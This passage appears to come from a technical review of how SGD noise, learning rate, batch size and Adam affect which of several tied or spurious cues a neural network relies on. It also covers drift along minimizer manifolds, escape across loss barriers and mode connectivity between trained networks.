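Settings other than the learning rate also helped. The table gives the highest test accuracy Barsbey and colleagues obtained with a ResNet18 when they varied each setting.

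| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
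| High learning rate with a penalty on squared weights | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a digit to a photograph, and the photograph contains the core cue. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly, and adaptive sharpness-aware minimization explicitly searches for flatter solutions.

Several other settings matched high learning rates on accuracy alone. Barsbey and colleagues argue for high learning rates because these also made the networks easier to compress and increased their use of the core cue. Batch size and momentum also affect how noisy or large the steps are, so the results for them are not independent of the learning rate.

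On MNIST-CIFAR, searching directly for flatter solutions raised accuracy from about 26% to only 34%, well short of the best result from changing the learning rate. A preference for flat solutions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of the learning rate, at least with the measure of sharpness used in this experiment.

### A large initial rate changes the order of learning

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, describe an effect that does not require conflicting examples. In their model, an example can contain either of two patterns or both, and the patterns never contradict each other:

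- The first pattern is linear but noisy. A simple classifier can fit it, but learning it accurately takes many examples.
- The second consists of three nearly identical directions. The middle one has label +1 and the outer two have label −1, so no linear classifier can fit all three. A neural network can memorize them from a few examples.

Suppose 20% of examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% contain only the memorizable one and 60% contain both. At a small learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the second pattern, which is enough to fit the examples that contain both. Those examples then provide little signal about the linear pattern, so the network has to learn it from the 20% that contain only that pattern.

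With a large initial learning rate, the network learns the patterns in the opposite order. Noise keeps changing which ReLUs are active, which prevents the network from memorizing the three directions of the second pattern. It therefore first learns the linear pattern, using every example that contains it (80% of the data). It memorizes the second pattern only after the learning rate falls.

The formal theorem splits the examples differently and replaces minibatch noise with isotropic noise added to every gradient. With N examples and d dimensions per pattern, starting at the large learning rate reduces the final test error by a factor of about √(d/N), ignoring logarithmic factors.

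Li and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 images by adding a small patch that indicated the class. About 64% of the training images contained both a photograph and a patch, 20% only a photograph and 16% only a patch. At a small learning rate, the network learned the patch quickly and reached about 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with about 83% for a network trained at the same rate on the full dataset without patches. At a large rate, the network did not use the patch until the rate fell at epoch 30.

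They also trained at the small rate with random noise added before each layer of activation functions. Like the large learning rate, this delayed learning of the patch until they reduced the noise, so noise can replace large steps here.

Both mechanisms keep a network from settling permanently on an early solution in which learning one cue leaves little signal for learning another, but they do not necessarily favour the same kind of cue. In the model of Li and colleagues, a large learning rate favours the pattern that a linear classifier can fit. Spurious cues are often simple in this sense, so the order of learning alone could make a network rely on them more. In Barsbey and colleagues' account, the network learns the spurious cue first, but conflicting examples later push the network away from that cue.

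### A shortcut that almost always works

Those conflicting examples may be too rare to have this effect. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network whose input is d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, so neither number predicts it alone. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction λ of examples.

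If λ shrinks faster than 1/ln d as d grows, the network provably comes to rely on the shortcut. Its accuracy approaches 100% when the shortcut is right and 0% when it is wrong. This happens even when the network gets enough training that it would have learned the core rule without the shortcut.

The shortcut produces a much larger gradient at the start of training because it predicts the label by itself. Once the shortcut makes the network confident on most examples, the gradients from those examples become very small and the network stops learning the core rule.

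If λ stays constant, the conflicting examples eventually stop the shortcut from growing. In an idealized calculation for one hidden unit, this happens at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ). The weight on the core rule then grows at the relative rate

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ),

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes this take about 30 times as long. As λ approaches zero, where the cues are exactly tied, the rate also approaches zero.

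Simulations with 100 inputs supported the general prediction. When λ was large enough, some units learned the core rule while others kept the shortcut. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a similar division in networks trained on parity data. These networks eventually learned the core rule perfectly even when the spurious cue was right 99% of the time, though this delayed learning considerably. Both sets of experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the networks could not memorize the exceptions.

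LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof is compatible with Barsbey and colleagues' observation that large learning rates help. The proof assumes a small learning rate and a vanishing share of conflicting examples, whereas Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate and kept that share at 2.5% or more in the datasets they constructed.

### Experiments with fully tied cues

When two cues always agree in training, no conflicting examples push the network from one to the other. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* reports that adding such examples in the earlier experiment with symbols and low-level patterns, by making some of the training patterns false, led the networks to use the symbols as well.

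In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They tested three architectures with ten random initializations each. Networks of every architecture relied most on colour, and the ranking of cues varied little between initializations. For two of the architectures, accuracy was near 100% when the researchers labelled the test images by colour and about 33% (chance) when they used another cue. On face photographs, networks generally relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age.

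*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an equally strong preference for the simplest of several fully predictive features, across different architectures, optimizers and forms of regularization. These results suggest that differences between equally predictive cues can determine which one a network relies on, without unusually strong noise. Scimeca and colleagues estimated these differences by finding how large a network had to be to memorize the labels for each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

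They also trained networks to use a particular cue, shifted the weights once in a random direction, and retrained the networks on images in which the cues were tied. After small shifts, the networks kept their original cue. After larger ones, those that had used shape, scale or orientation increasingly switched to colour. Noise strong enough to move a network away from its original cue might therefore lead different runs to the same cue, but a single shift before retraining is not the same as noise at every step.

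A direct test would keep both cues fully predictive, vary the learning rate, batch size or label noise, and train networks from many seeds at each setting. No clear example of such a test has turned up in the literature, though one may exist. Li and colleagues' work gives a reason to expect an effect, since the mechanism they describe does not depend on conflicts between cues. If every example contained both patterns, a large learning rate might consistently lead the network to rely on the linear one and a small rate on the memorizable one, though their theorem does not cover this case.

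### Average reliance and agreement between runs

The average share of a cue can change without runs becoming more alike. Suppose every run gives the core cue a share of 0.3 at a low learning rate, while at a high rate half the runs give it 0.5 and half give it 0.9. The average rises to 0.7, but the share now depends on the seed. Conversely, in the model with cubed weights, label noise brings scattered shares together at ½ without changing their average.

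Only a fall in the spread between runs would show that a higher learning rate helps settle ties. Barsbey and colleagues report average accuracies, which show a shift towards the core cue but not whether the seeds agree more closely. They also excluded learning rates at which any seed diverged or lost more than 25% of its test accuracy. This is reasonable when looking for useful settings, but it removes some of the cases in which seeds differ most.

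Three seeds would be too few in any case to measure how consistently runs favour the same cue. If one cue wins in 80% of runs, three runs will all favour the same cue about 52% of the time, but ten runs will do so only about 11% of the time. The consistency that Scimeca and colleagues found is therefore much stronger evidence that training reliably favours one of the equally predictive cues.

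## How long the drift takes compared with real training runs

Noise can determine which cue a network uses only if training lasts long enough. At a small learning rate η, fitting the data takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while moving a fixed distance along the minimizer manifold takes a number proportional to 1/η².

### Fitting time and drift time

As in the analysis of Li, Wang and Arora, each step pulls the weights toward the manifold by an amount proportional to the learning rate η and pushes them along it by an amount proportional to η². Dividing η by 10 therefore makes fitting take 10 times as many steps and drifting take 100 times as many. Crossing into a separate basin is even slower, because the number of steps it takes grows exponentially with 1/η.

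In the squared model with two cues, the speed has a simple formula. With label noise of variance σ² and batches of B examples, each step changes ln uⱼ by

2η²(σ²/B) aⱼ(m − aⱼ), where m = [pa₁² + (1 − p)a₂²]/[pa₁ + (1 − p)a₂].

The quantity m is a weighted average of the two amplitudes. The weight on a cue shrinks if that cue's amplitude is above m and grows if it is below.

With amplitudes of 2 and 1, equal starting shares, σ = 1 and B = 1, m is 5/3, and each step lowers ln u₁ by 4η²/3 and raises ln u₂ by the same amount. At this rate, u₁/u₂ falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 3/(8η²) steps, or about 3,750 steps at η = 0.01 and 375,000 at η = 0.001. The drift speeds up slightly, so the exact figures are nearer 3,200 and 320,000. By then the stronger cue's share has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

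Fitting is much faster than the drift. The curvature at equal shares is 6, so an error in the output shrinks by a factor of e in about 17 steps at η = 0.01 and 167 at η = 0.001. The drift takes about 225 times as long as fitting at the higher learning rate and 2,250 times as long at the lower one.

### Step counts from published runs

Two papers give settings for a rough comparison. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text from the C4 dataset. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) pretrained Transformers on artificial text, then fine-tuned them for ten passes on tasks with 100,000 examples each. At an assumed batch size of 32, ten passes would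 take about 31,000 steps.

| Run | Optimizer | Learning rate | Steps | 1/η | 1/η² | Steps as a multiple of 1/η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Vyas and colleagues) | SGD with momentum | 0.05 | 12,000 | 20 | 400 | 30 |
| Language-model pretraining (Vyas and colleagues) | Adam | 0.0006 | 4,800 | 1,700 | 2.8 million | 0.002 |
| Language-model pretraining (Liu and colleagues) | AdamW | 0.001 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.03 |
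| Fine-tuning (Liu and colleagues) | AdamW | 0.0001 | 31,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 0.0003 |

AdamW is Adam with a separate weight-decay step. All four runs lasted more than 1/η steps, but only the image classifier's run lasted more than 1/η² steps.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Under SGD, the drift slows in proportion to the batch size. One version of the image classifier used batches of 512, which lowers its multiple from 30 to about 0.06. Momentum of 0.9, the value Vyas and colleagues used, makes the effective learning rate ten times larger and the drift 100 times faster, which raises the multiple to about 6.

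The speed of the drift depends on curvature as much as on the learning rate. In the two-cue model, doubling both amplitudes doubles the curvature h and quadruples the drift speed, so ηh is a better guide to the speed than η alone. At the edge of stability, ηh is about 2 in the sharpest direction, however small η is. Fitting and drifting could then take similar numbers of steps in that direction, though the small-step formula no longer holds there. Movement that depends on much flatter directions could take far longer than the times in the table.

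Lowering the learning rate during training also reduces the total drift. The drift per step is proportional to η², so a rate that falls linearly to zero produces a third as much drift as one held at its starting value for the same number of steps. Cutting the rate tenfold makes the drift 100 times slower. Most of the drift therefore happens while the learning rate is near its peak.

### Adam's slow drift

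The SGD formula is also wrong for the three language-model runs because they use Adam, which rescales every weight's step. Li, Wen and Lyu proved that the drift under Adam still takes about 1/η² steps. In their analysis, Adam first gets close to the manifold in about (1/η) ln(1/η) steps. A stochastic differential equation then describes its average behaviour over the next T/η² steps, with an error of order η^0.25, up to logarithmic factors.

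Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and the setting β₂ determines how slowly this average changes. The theorem's proof assumes that 1 − β₂ shrinks in proportion to η², the square of the learning rate, so that the average changes about as slowly as the weights drift. At the common values β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, the average adapts in about 1,000 steps, while the drift takes on the order of 1/η², or a million, steps. The analysis also leaves out weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW.

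Adam drifts toward a different kind of flatness because it rescales each weight's gradient. With label noise, the typical size of weight j's gradient near the manifold is proportional to √Hⱼⱼ, where Hⱼⱼ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. Adam divides by this size, so weight j contributes ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ to the drift instead of ∇Hⱼⱼ. This equals 2∇√Hⱼⱼ, so the drift stops only where the sum of √Hⱼⱼ over all weights has zero gradient along the manifold.

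Li, Wen and Lyu tested the consequences on two tasks. The first was sparse recovery with 10,000 inputs, of which 50 mattered. Adam's test error dropped sharply to near zero at about 420 training examples, whereas SGD's fell more gradually as the number of examples grew. The second was recovering a low-rank matrix with linear networks of two and five layers. There Adam reached a lower sum of square roots than SGD but a higher Hessian trace and a higher test error.

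This change also affects tied cues. In the models that raise each weight to the power k, the trace depended on the share through p^q + (1 − p)^q, with q = 2 − 2/k. Taking square roots halves the exponent to 1 − 1/k, which is below 1 for every k above 1. The penalty is then strictly concave by the convexity rule, so each run moves toward whichever cue has the larger weight when it reaches the manifold. This assumes that Adam's running average keeps up with the drift, as it does at common settings. In the cubed model, label noise under Adam would therefore push runs toward one cue or the other instead of toward an even split.

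Even unequal amplitudes no longer guarantee a single outcome in the squared model. With amplitudes of 2 and 1, the sum of square roots is highest where the stronger cue's share is ⅔. Runs drift toward the stronger cue if they start above this share and toward the weaker one if they start below it.

When noise dominates the gradients, the speed of the drift under Adam doesn't depend on the noise variance or batch size. At equal shares in this example, u₁/u₂ falls by a factor of e in about 2/η² steps, or two million at η = 0.001. But each Adam step has a size of about η regardless of the gradient, so the time depends on how large η is relative to the weights, which are 0.5 and 0.7 here. Language models often start with weights of around 0.02, and if the output compensated for the smaller weights, the estimate would be roughly 1,000 times shorter. This calculation alone therefore can't show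 that a pretraining run is too short for the drift.

### Single-pass training

Vyas and colleagues tested whether minibatch noise helps when a network sees each example about once. They varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate and compared runs after the same number of steps, so a larger batch reduced the noise but required more computation. They repeated the comparison with many passes over a small subset of the same data, using 50,000 images for the ResNet-18 and about 100 million tokens for GPT-2-small.

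With repeated data, large-batch runs improved faster at first, but small-batch runs eventually reached a lower test loss. With fresh data, larger batches gave a lower loss at every step count, and small batches helped only because each step took less computation. For the ResNet-18, larger batches did worse when compared at the same number of examples. A third comparison, on the large photograph collection ImageNet, gave the same pattern, although its "single-pass" runs made ten passes with data augmentation. All the curves average at least four runs.

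Vyas and colleagues switched some runs to larger batches partway through to find out whether noise had led training somewhere else. One GPT-2-small run went from batches of 64 to 512 after 2,880 of its 4,800 steps. Its loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as a run that used large batches throughout, but shifted in time. They concluded that SGD noisily follows the path gradient descent would take, which they called the "golden path".

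A ResNet-18 was trained for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 32, then switched to 512. Soon after the switch, its predictions differed from those of a large-batch network with the same loss by almost exactly as much as the predictions of two large-batch networks with different seeds differed from each other. The result also held for GPT-2-small, and for image classifiers that all started from the same initial weights.

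This is good evidence that the noise did not lead to a distinct kind of solution on familiar data. It is weaker evidence about whether noise affects the choice between tied cues, because that choice shows only on inputs where the cues conflict. The comparison also uses the ordinary difference between seeds as its baseline, so if seeds already determined which cue each network used, the same disagreement would appear with and without the extra noise.

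The theoretical support is also limited. Vyas and colleagues proved that SGD's average path equals the gradient-descent path when the loss is quadratic and the noise is isotropic. But a quadratic loss has constant curvature, so assuming one already excludes the drift.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) likewise found that a schedule of changing batch sizes reached a lower validation loss than small-batch training in single-pass pretraining. Its explanation is that every batch contains new text, so the training and validation losses estimate the same quantity.

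Noise can still affect sharpness without improving the loss. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) calculated how Adam's memory of past gradients changes its bias toward flat or sharp regions. Raising β₂ strengthens a push toward sharper regions when batches are large, but minibatch noise reverses this effect when they are small, so a higher β₂ can then counteract the push. They report that experiments, including one on single-pass pretraining, support the qualitative predictions. Their approximation holds for about 1/η steps, so this effect can appear long before the slow drift has moved the weights far.

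### Models with equal pretraining loss

Liu and colleagues argued instead that solutions with the same pretraining loss can differ in useful ways and that SGD noise favours the better ones. In their theory, the gradient noise never vanishes because language is unpredictable, so even a model that gives every possible next word its true probability makes errors on individual words.

This noise has the same shape as label noise. Suppose a missing word is "yes" with probability q, and the model has a single parameter θ, the log-odds it assigns to "yes". When θ is correct, the gradient on one example is q − 1 if the word is "yes" and q otherwise. Its variance is q(1 − q), which is also the second derivative of the average loss. In general, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian wherever the model's probabilities are exactly right. Li, Wang and Arora's theorem then implies that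 SGD drifts toward a lower Hessian trace at a speed proportional to η²/B, even without artificial label noise.

To reach this regime, Liu and colleagues generated text from known sources, including a random grammar and a small language model, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They measured the trace and the accuracy on later tasks in three comparisons:

- **Longer training.** After the loss had levelled off, SGD kept lowering the trace. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on a task from the random grammar and by 4.0 points on one from a simpler source of text.
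- **Adversarial training.** The researchers trained one model with an extra objective designed to harm its later performance. It had the same pretraining loss as an ordinary model, 3.20, but a trace of 19.3 instead of 8.0 and an accuracy of 50.2% instead of 55.7%.
- **Model size.** Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones had a lower trace, which fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

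Only the comparison of longer and shorter training bears directly on the drift. The adversarial model shows that equal-loss solutions can differ, but its extra objective caused the difference. The models of different sizes had different numbers of weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the drift either.

Even the longer runs are hard to reconcile with the simple time estimate. At their learning rate of 0.001 and the paper's usual batch size of 4,096, B/η² is about four billion steps. Either the trace slopes much more steeply in these networks than in the two-cue model, or some of the change came from small remaining improvements in the loss. The reported spread in accuracy comes from repeating only the later training with five seeds, so it doesn't show whether separate pretraining runs approach the same solution.

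A small one-layer Transformer can fill in a missing bracket in a balanced sequence by computing the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answers. Liu and colleagues also proved that the flattest solution computes the difference, which solves a later task on unbalanced sequences too. The proof does not show that SGD reaches this solution in a realistic number of steps.

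*Nexus*, a 2026 paper, extends the comparison to models with 130 million to 3 billion weights. It proposes an optimizer that makes gradients from different tasks more similar. At nearly the same pretraining loss, this optimizer lowered the 3-billion-weight model's loss on unfamiliar data by 0.012 and raised its accuracy on complex reasoning tasks by up to 15%. Equal-loss solutions therefore differ at this scale too, but the improvement came from changing the optimizer, not from noise.

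### Which runs leave enough time

The drift is most likely to have enough time when a network trains with SGD for many epochs. Learning rates are often between 0.01 and 0.1, runs last tens of thousands of steps, and momentum speeds up the drift. The 195,000-step runs of Damian and colleagues, in which label noise improved poor networks, are consistent with this. But label noise, data augmentation or something similar has to keep the noise going after the network fits the training data. If two solutions are nearly tied, the run may still end before the drift settles on one. The earlier example with a 1% difference in amplitude would need about 44,000 steps at η = 0.05 and B = 1, and larger batches multiply that number.

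In single-pass pretraining, the noise persists, but the drift probably has too little time to determine which solution training reaches. Learning rates are around 0.001 or lower, and Liu and colleagues saw the trace fall only on artificial text, where the loss had almost reached its minimum. They note that getting that close to the minimum on real large-scale data is currently too expensive. Some drift could still occur, especially for small weights, because it is uncertain how fast the drift is under Adam, but Vyas and colleagues found no benefit from it in the loss.

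Short fine-tuning leaves the least time for drift. The example in the table runs for only about 0.0003 of the roughly 1/η² steps that drift needs, and it would still be too short if that estimate were a thousand times too high. Noise with a component along the manifold can still move the weights at random, because random displacement grows as η√N over N steps, while drift grows as η²N. If gradient noise and slopes are of order 1, the random displacement in this example is about 0.018 and the drift is about 0.0003, so the noise scatters runs much more than it moves them toward a common solution.

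## Movement within one family of solutions and choice between separate families

Even with unlimited time, drift only moves the weights along the minimizer manifold that training has reached. If solutions that use different cues lie in separate basins, noise late in training can refine the current solution but cannot change which cue the network uses. If a low-loss path joins these solutions, drift could in principle switch the network to a different cue.

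### Barriers and connecting paths

A set of minimizers is connected if a continuous path within the set joins any two of its members. To compare two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, researchers choose a path θ(t) that runs from θ₁ at t = 0 to θ₂ at t = 1. The loss barrier along this path is the largest value of

L(θ(t)) − [(1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)].

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) calls two networks mode connected along a path if the path has no barrier. If both networks have the same loss, the barrier is how far the loss rises along the path between them. Linear mode connectivity means that the straight line between their weights has no barrier.

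The solutions of the weighted-sum model form a line, so averaging the weights of a model that uses only the animal and one that uses only the background gives another perfect fit.

In the squared model, a path between two solutions must curve to keep the loss at zero. With both amplitudes equal to 1, the solutions form the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1. A quarter of this circle joins (1, 0), which uses only the first cue, to (0, 1), which uses only the second. At the midpoint of the straight line between these two points, (½, ½), the output is half the label and the loss is ⅛.

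In other networks, reordering the neurons removes the barrier. For example, two ReLU units can together compute the function x. One has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and handles positive inputs, while the other has weights of −1 and handles negative inputs. A second network with the same units in the opposite order has the opposite sign on every weight. Halfway between the two networks, all the weights are zero, and so is the output. Swapping the units in one network makes the two sets of weights identical.

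Training does not renumber neurons, so the straight line between the original networks still has a barrier. But the reordered network computes the same function, and a path without a barrier leads to it. A path to any reordered copy is enough to show that a network could switch to the cue another network uses.

Extra weights can also join separate families. In the u·v·x model, as in the identity task, the solutions form two branches, and any path between them crosses uv = 0, where the loss is ½. If the output is (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x, the second pair of weights can compensate while the first pair shrinks to zero, changes sign and grows back, so the loss stays at zero throughout. Lubana and colleagues conclude from earlier theorems that, in a sufficiently overparametrized network, a continuous low-loss path joins any two minimizers, even if they use different cues.

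### Why drift stops at a barrier

At a small learning rate, label noise makes the weights descend L + (ησ²/4B) tr H on average. If the weights start to climb a barrier in the loss, the slope of L pushes them back, even if the trace is lower on the other side. Suppose crossing the barrier would lower the trace by 20. With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and B = 1, this could offset a rise in loss of at most 0.05. At η = 0.001, it could offset only 0.005. As the learning rate tends to zero, any barrier of fixed height stops the drift, and only an unusually large random fluctuation can carry the weights across.

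### How long an escape takes

The simplest estimate assumes that the gradient noise has the same strength in every direction, with variance σ² for a single example. SGD then moves roughly like a particle shaken by heat, at an effective temperature of

T = ησ²/(2B).

The average time to cross a barrier of height ΔL is proportional to exp(ΔL/T), which is called the Arrhenius law in chemistry and physics. A barrier of height 10T multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000, and one of height 30T multiplies it by about 10¹³. A move that would take 1,000 steps without a barrier would take about 22 million steps with the first barrier and 10¹⁶ with the second. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size halves T, so the barrier of height 10T becomes 20T in the new units and multiplies the waiting time by about 490 million.

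In the u·v·x model, the barrier is ½. With σ = 1 and B = 1, this is 10 times the temperature at a learning rate of η = 0.1 and 100 times the temperature at η = 0.01, where the waiting-time factor is about 10⁴³.

Label noise of moderate size never makes this crossing. The sum u + v is positive on one branch and negative on the other, so a crossing must change its sign. Each step multiplies the sum by 1 − ηr, where r is again the gap between the output and the noisy label, so the sign changes only if ηr exceeds 1. At η = 0.1, that requires a gap above 10. The Arrhenius law depends on noise that acts in every direction, and label noise does not, so the effective temperature is only a guide.

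### Convergence time and the long-run distribution

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved a more general escape law. The average number of steps that SGD needs to reach the lowest loss is approximately

exp(E/η),

where E depends on the shape of the loss and on the noise. Their upper and lower bounds have nearly the same exponent at small learning rates. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, E is 2/σ² times the height of the relevant barrier, in agreement with the temperature above for B = 1.

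The average time SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum can depend mainly on a barrier that is off the direct route. Azizian and colleagues tested SGD on a function of two weights that has three minima, starting near the middle one. The lowest minimum was on one side, but some runs first fell into another deep minimum on the opposite side. The time these runs took to escape it made up most of the average. In 500 runs at each learning rate η, the logarithm of the average time rose almost linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one.

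Movement within a connected family of minimizers faces almost no barrier on this exponential scale. The theory therefore treats the whole family as a single state and does not describe drift inside it.

An earlier paper by the same team, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024), describes where SGD spends its time if training never stops. The fraction of time near a connected set i of points with zero gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η). Under the same Gaussian noise, the energy Eᵢ is 2/σ² times the loss on that set, up to a constant. Two families with equal loss therefore have equal energy, and the exponential factor is the same for both.

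The theorem gives only the exponential part of the ratio, so training could still spend ten times as long near one family as near another. Azizian and colleagues illustrate their results with Himmelblau's function, which has two weights and four separate minima, all with zero loss. Under a standard approximation for isotropic noise, the time spent near each minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the Hessian's determinant. This gives shares of about 34%, 28%, 22% and 16%, with the largest going to the widest minimum.

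Noise of uneven strength can change the energies, so the region SGD visits most may not have the lowest loss. SGD could then spend nearly all its time in one of two equal-loss families. This preference would eventually erase the influence of the initial weights, but only if training runs long enough for SGD to cross the barriers repeatedly.

The widths of the families may matter in shorter experiments too. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks relying on other cues increasingly switched to colour after a large random shift in their weights and retraining. That would be expected if colour-based solutions occupy more of the nearby weight space, but the experiment did not measure this directly.

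### A power law when the noise depends on the loss

The theorems of Azizian and colleagues assume that the noise never vanishes in any direction. Minibatch noise breaks this assumption when a network fits every label. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, therefore let the noise depend on the loss. For squared error, they derived an approximate noise covariance near a minimum of

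(2L/B)H,

where H is the Hessian at the minimum. The noise weakens as the loss falls, and it has almost no strength in flat directions. By rescaling time in proportion to the loss, they obtained an equation with constant noise in which log L replaces L. The escape rate is then proportional to

(Lₛ/L₀)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2).

Here L₀ is the loss at the minimum, Lₛ is the loss at the saddle where the weights cross, h is the curvature in the escape direction, and n is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues.

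This formula depends on the ratio of the losses, whereas the Arrhenius law depends on their difference. Suppose B/(ηh) is 10 and n is 2, so the exponent is −10. Climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 then lowers the rate by a factor of about 1,000, while climbing from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers it by a factor of only 2.4. The Arrhenius law would give the same factor for both. At zero loss, the formula correctly gives an escape rate of zero, since there is no noise.

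Under the power law, despite its name, the waiting time still grows exponentially with B/η. The disagreement is over how the exponent depends on the barrier's height, and it comes from different assumptions about the noise.

| Feature | Azizian and colleagues | Mori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strength | Never zero | Proportional to the loss |
| Directions of the noise | All | Mainly those with high curvature |
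| Loss function | General smooth functions | Squared error in the main derivation |
| Training steps | Discrete | Continuous-time approximation |
| Exact fit to fixed labels | Left to future work | No escape |

The large-deviations method can handle both kinds of noise. Azizian and colleagues applied it to a version of Mori and colleagues' noise model and obtained a lower bound on the energy of competing solutions. This bound depends on the logarithm of the loss.

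Mori and colleagues found that the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, in both a fully connected and a convolutional network. They tested the escape formula less directly. In a network with 10 hidden units that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, they measured how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold. The times followed the predicted power law with n = 9, a value they chose to match the data after estimating n at about 10 from the Hessian. Crossing the threshold shows how far the loss fluctuates near a minimum, but it doesn't require the network to enter another basin.

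The derivation also assumes that the directions of high curvature stay the same throughout the basin. The u·v·x model breaks this assumption because the gradient noise disappears at the origin, where the weights would need to cross. Neither formula can therefore substitute for examining the path between two particular solutions.

### Paths between trained networks

Real networks have far fewer isolated solutions than these small models might suggest. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. reported curved low-loss paths between networks trained with different seeds, as Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab recount in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025). Draxler et al.'s method places intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained networks, then trains them to lower their loss while simulated springs keep them in a chain. It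 adds more wherever the loss between neighbours remains high. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) also found curves with reasonably high accuracy between networks trained by different methods.

Independently trained networks are less often connected by a straight line of low loss. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), researchers conjectured in 2022 that such networks lie in one approximately convex basin once their neurons are suitably reordered, and experiments in 2023 supported the conjecture.

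Greater width also helps connect solutions. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) notes that earlier work needed both reordering and very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 with 32 times its usual width. Its experiments found straight low-loss paths between sufficiently wide networks without reordering, provided the researchers rescaled the averaged network's outputs before computing probabilities. Ordinary training does not include this rescaling, so SGD could still encounter a barrier on the same line.

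Transformers have more symmetries than the reordering of neurons. For example, one matrix can rotate an internal representation and the next can undo the rotation. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes the evidence by noting that straight connections typically fail between the raw weights but often appear after researchers account for such symmetries. Recent work extends the search to larger and less uniform models:

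- *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) develops a way to align independently trained models that divide their work among several subnetworks.
- *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) proposes a method in which both models learn symmetry transformations toward a shared line.

Finding a path by these methods does not show that training would follow it, or that paths exist between networks that use different cues. Lubana and colleagues point out that networks trained on the same dataset often share biases, so most earlier connectivity experiments may have compared networks that used similar cues.

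### Networks that use different cues

To test this, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that indicated the class. One ResNet-18 trained on these images and learned to use the box. Another trained on images without boxes and learned to use the picture. Both networks could classify images in which the box and the picture agreed, but moving the box to a random position greatly reduced the first network's accuracy and left the second's unchanged.

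The straight line between the two networks had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons. They then searched for a quadratic path,

(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂,

where training adjusts the intermediate weights θ₁₂. This simple curve connected the networks without a barrier on the data used to find it. The networks were therefore not in strictly separate basins, although the cue that the model used changed along the path.

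The experiment provides limited evidence about ties because the networks learned different cues from different training images. Two networks trained from different seeds on the same tied cues might end up closer together.

Lubana and colleagues also conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after accounting for symmetries, the networks must use different cues. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Networks that use different cues can still have such a line between them, as in the weighted-sum model. Lubana and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is possible when the cues are similarly complex, which is more likely for close ties than for a simple box and a natural object.

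Fine-tuning suggests that a network may need a large learning rate to leave a region. Fine-tuning box-reliant networks on images without boxes at small or medium learning rates usually left them linearly connected to their starting points and still reliant on the box. A large learning rate created a barrier between the starting and final weights, and the network stopped relying on the box. If the box had predicted every label during the original training, even a small rate produced a barrier, because the network had learned nothing useful about the pictures.

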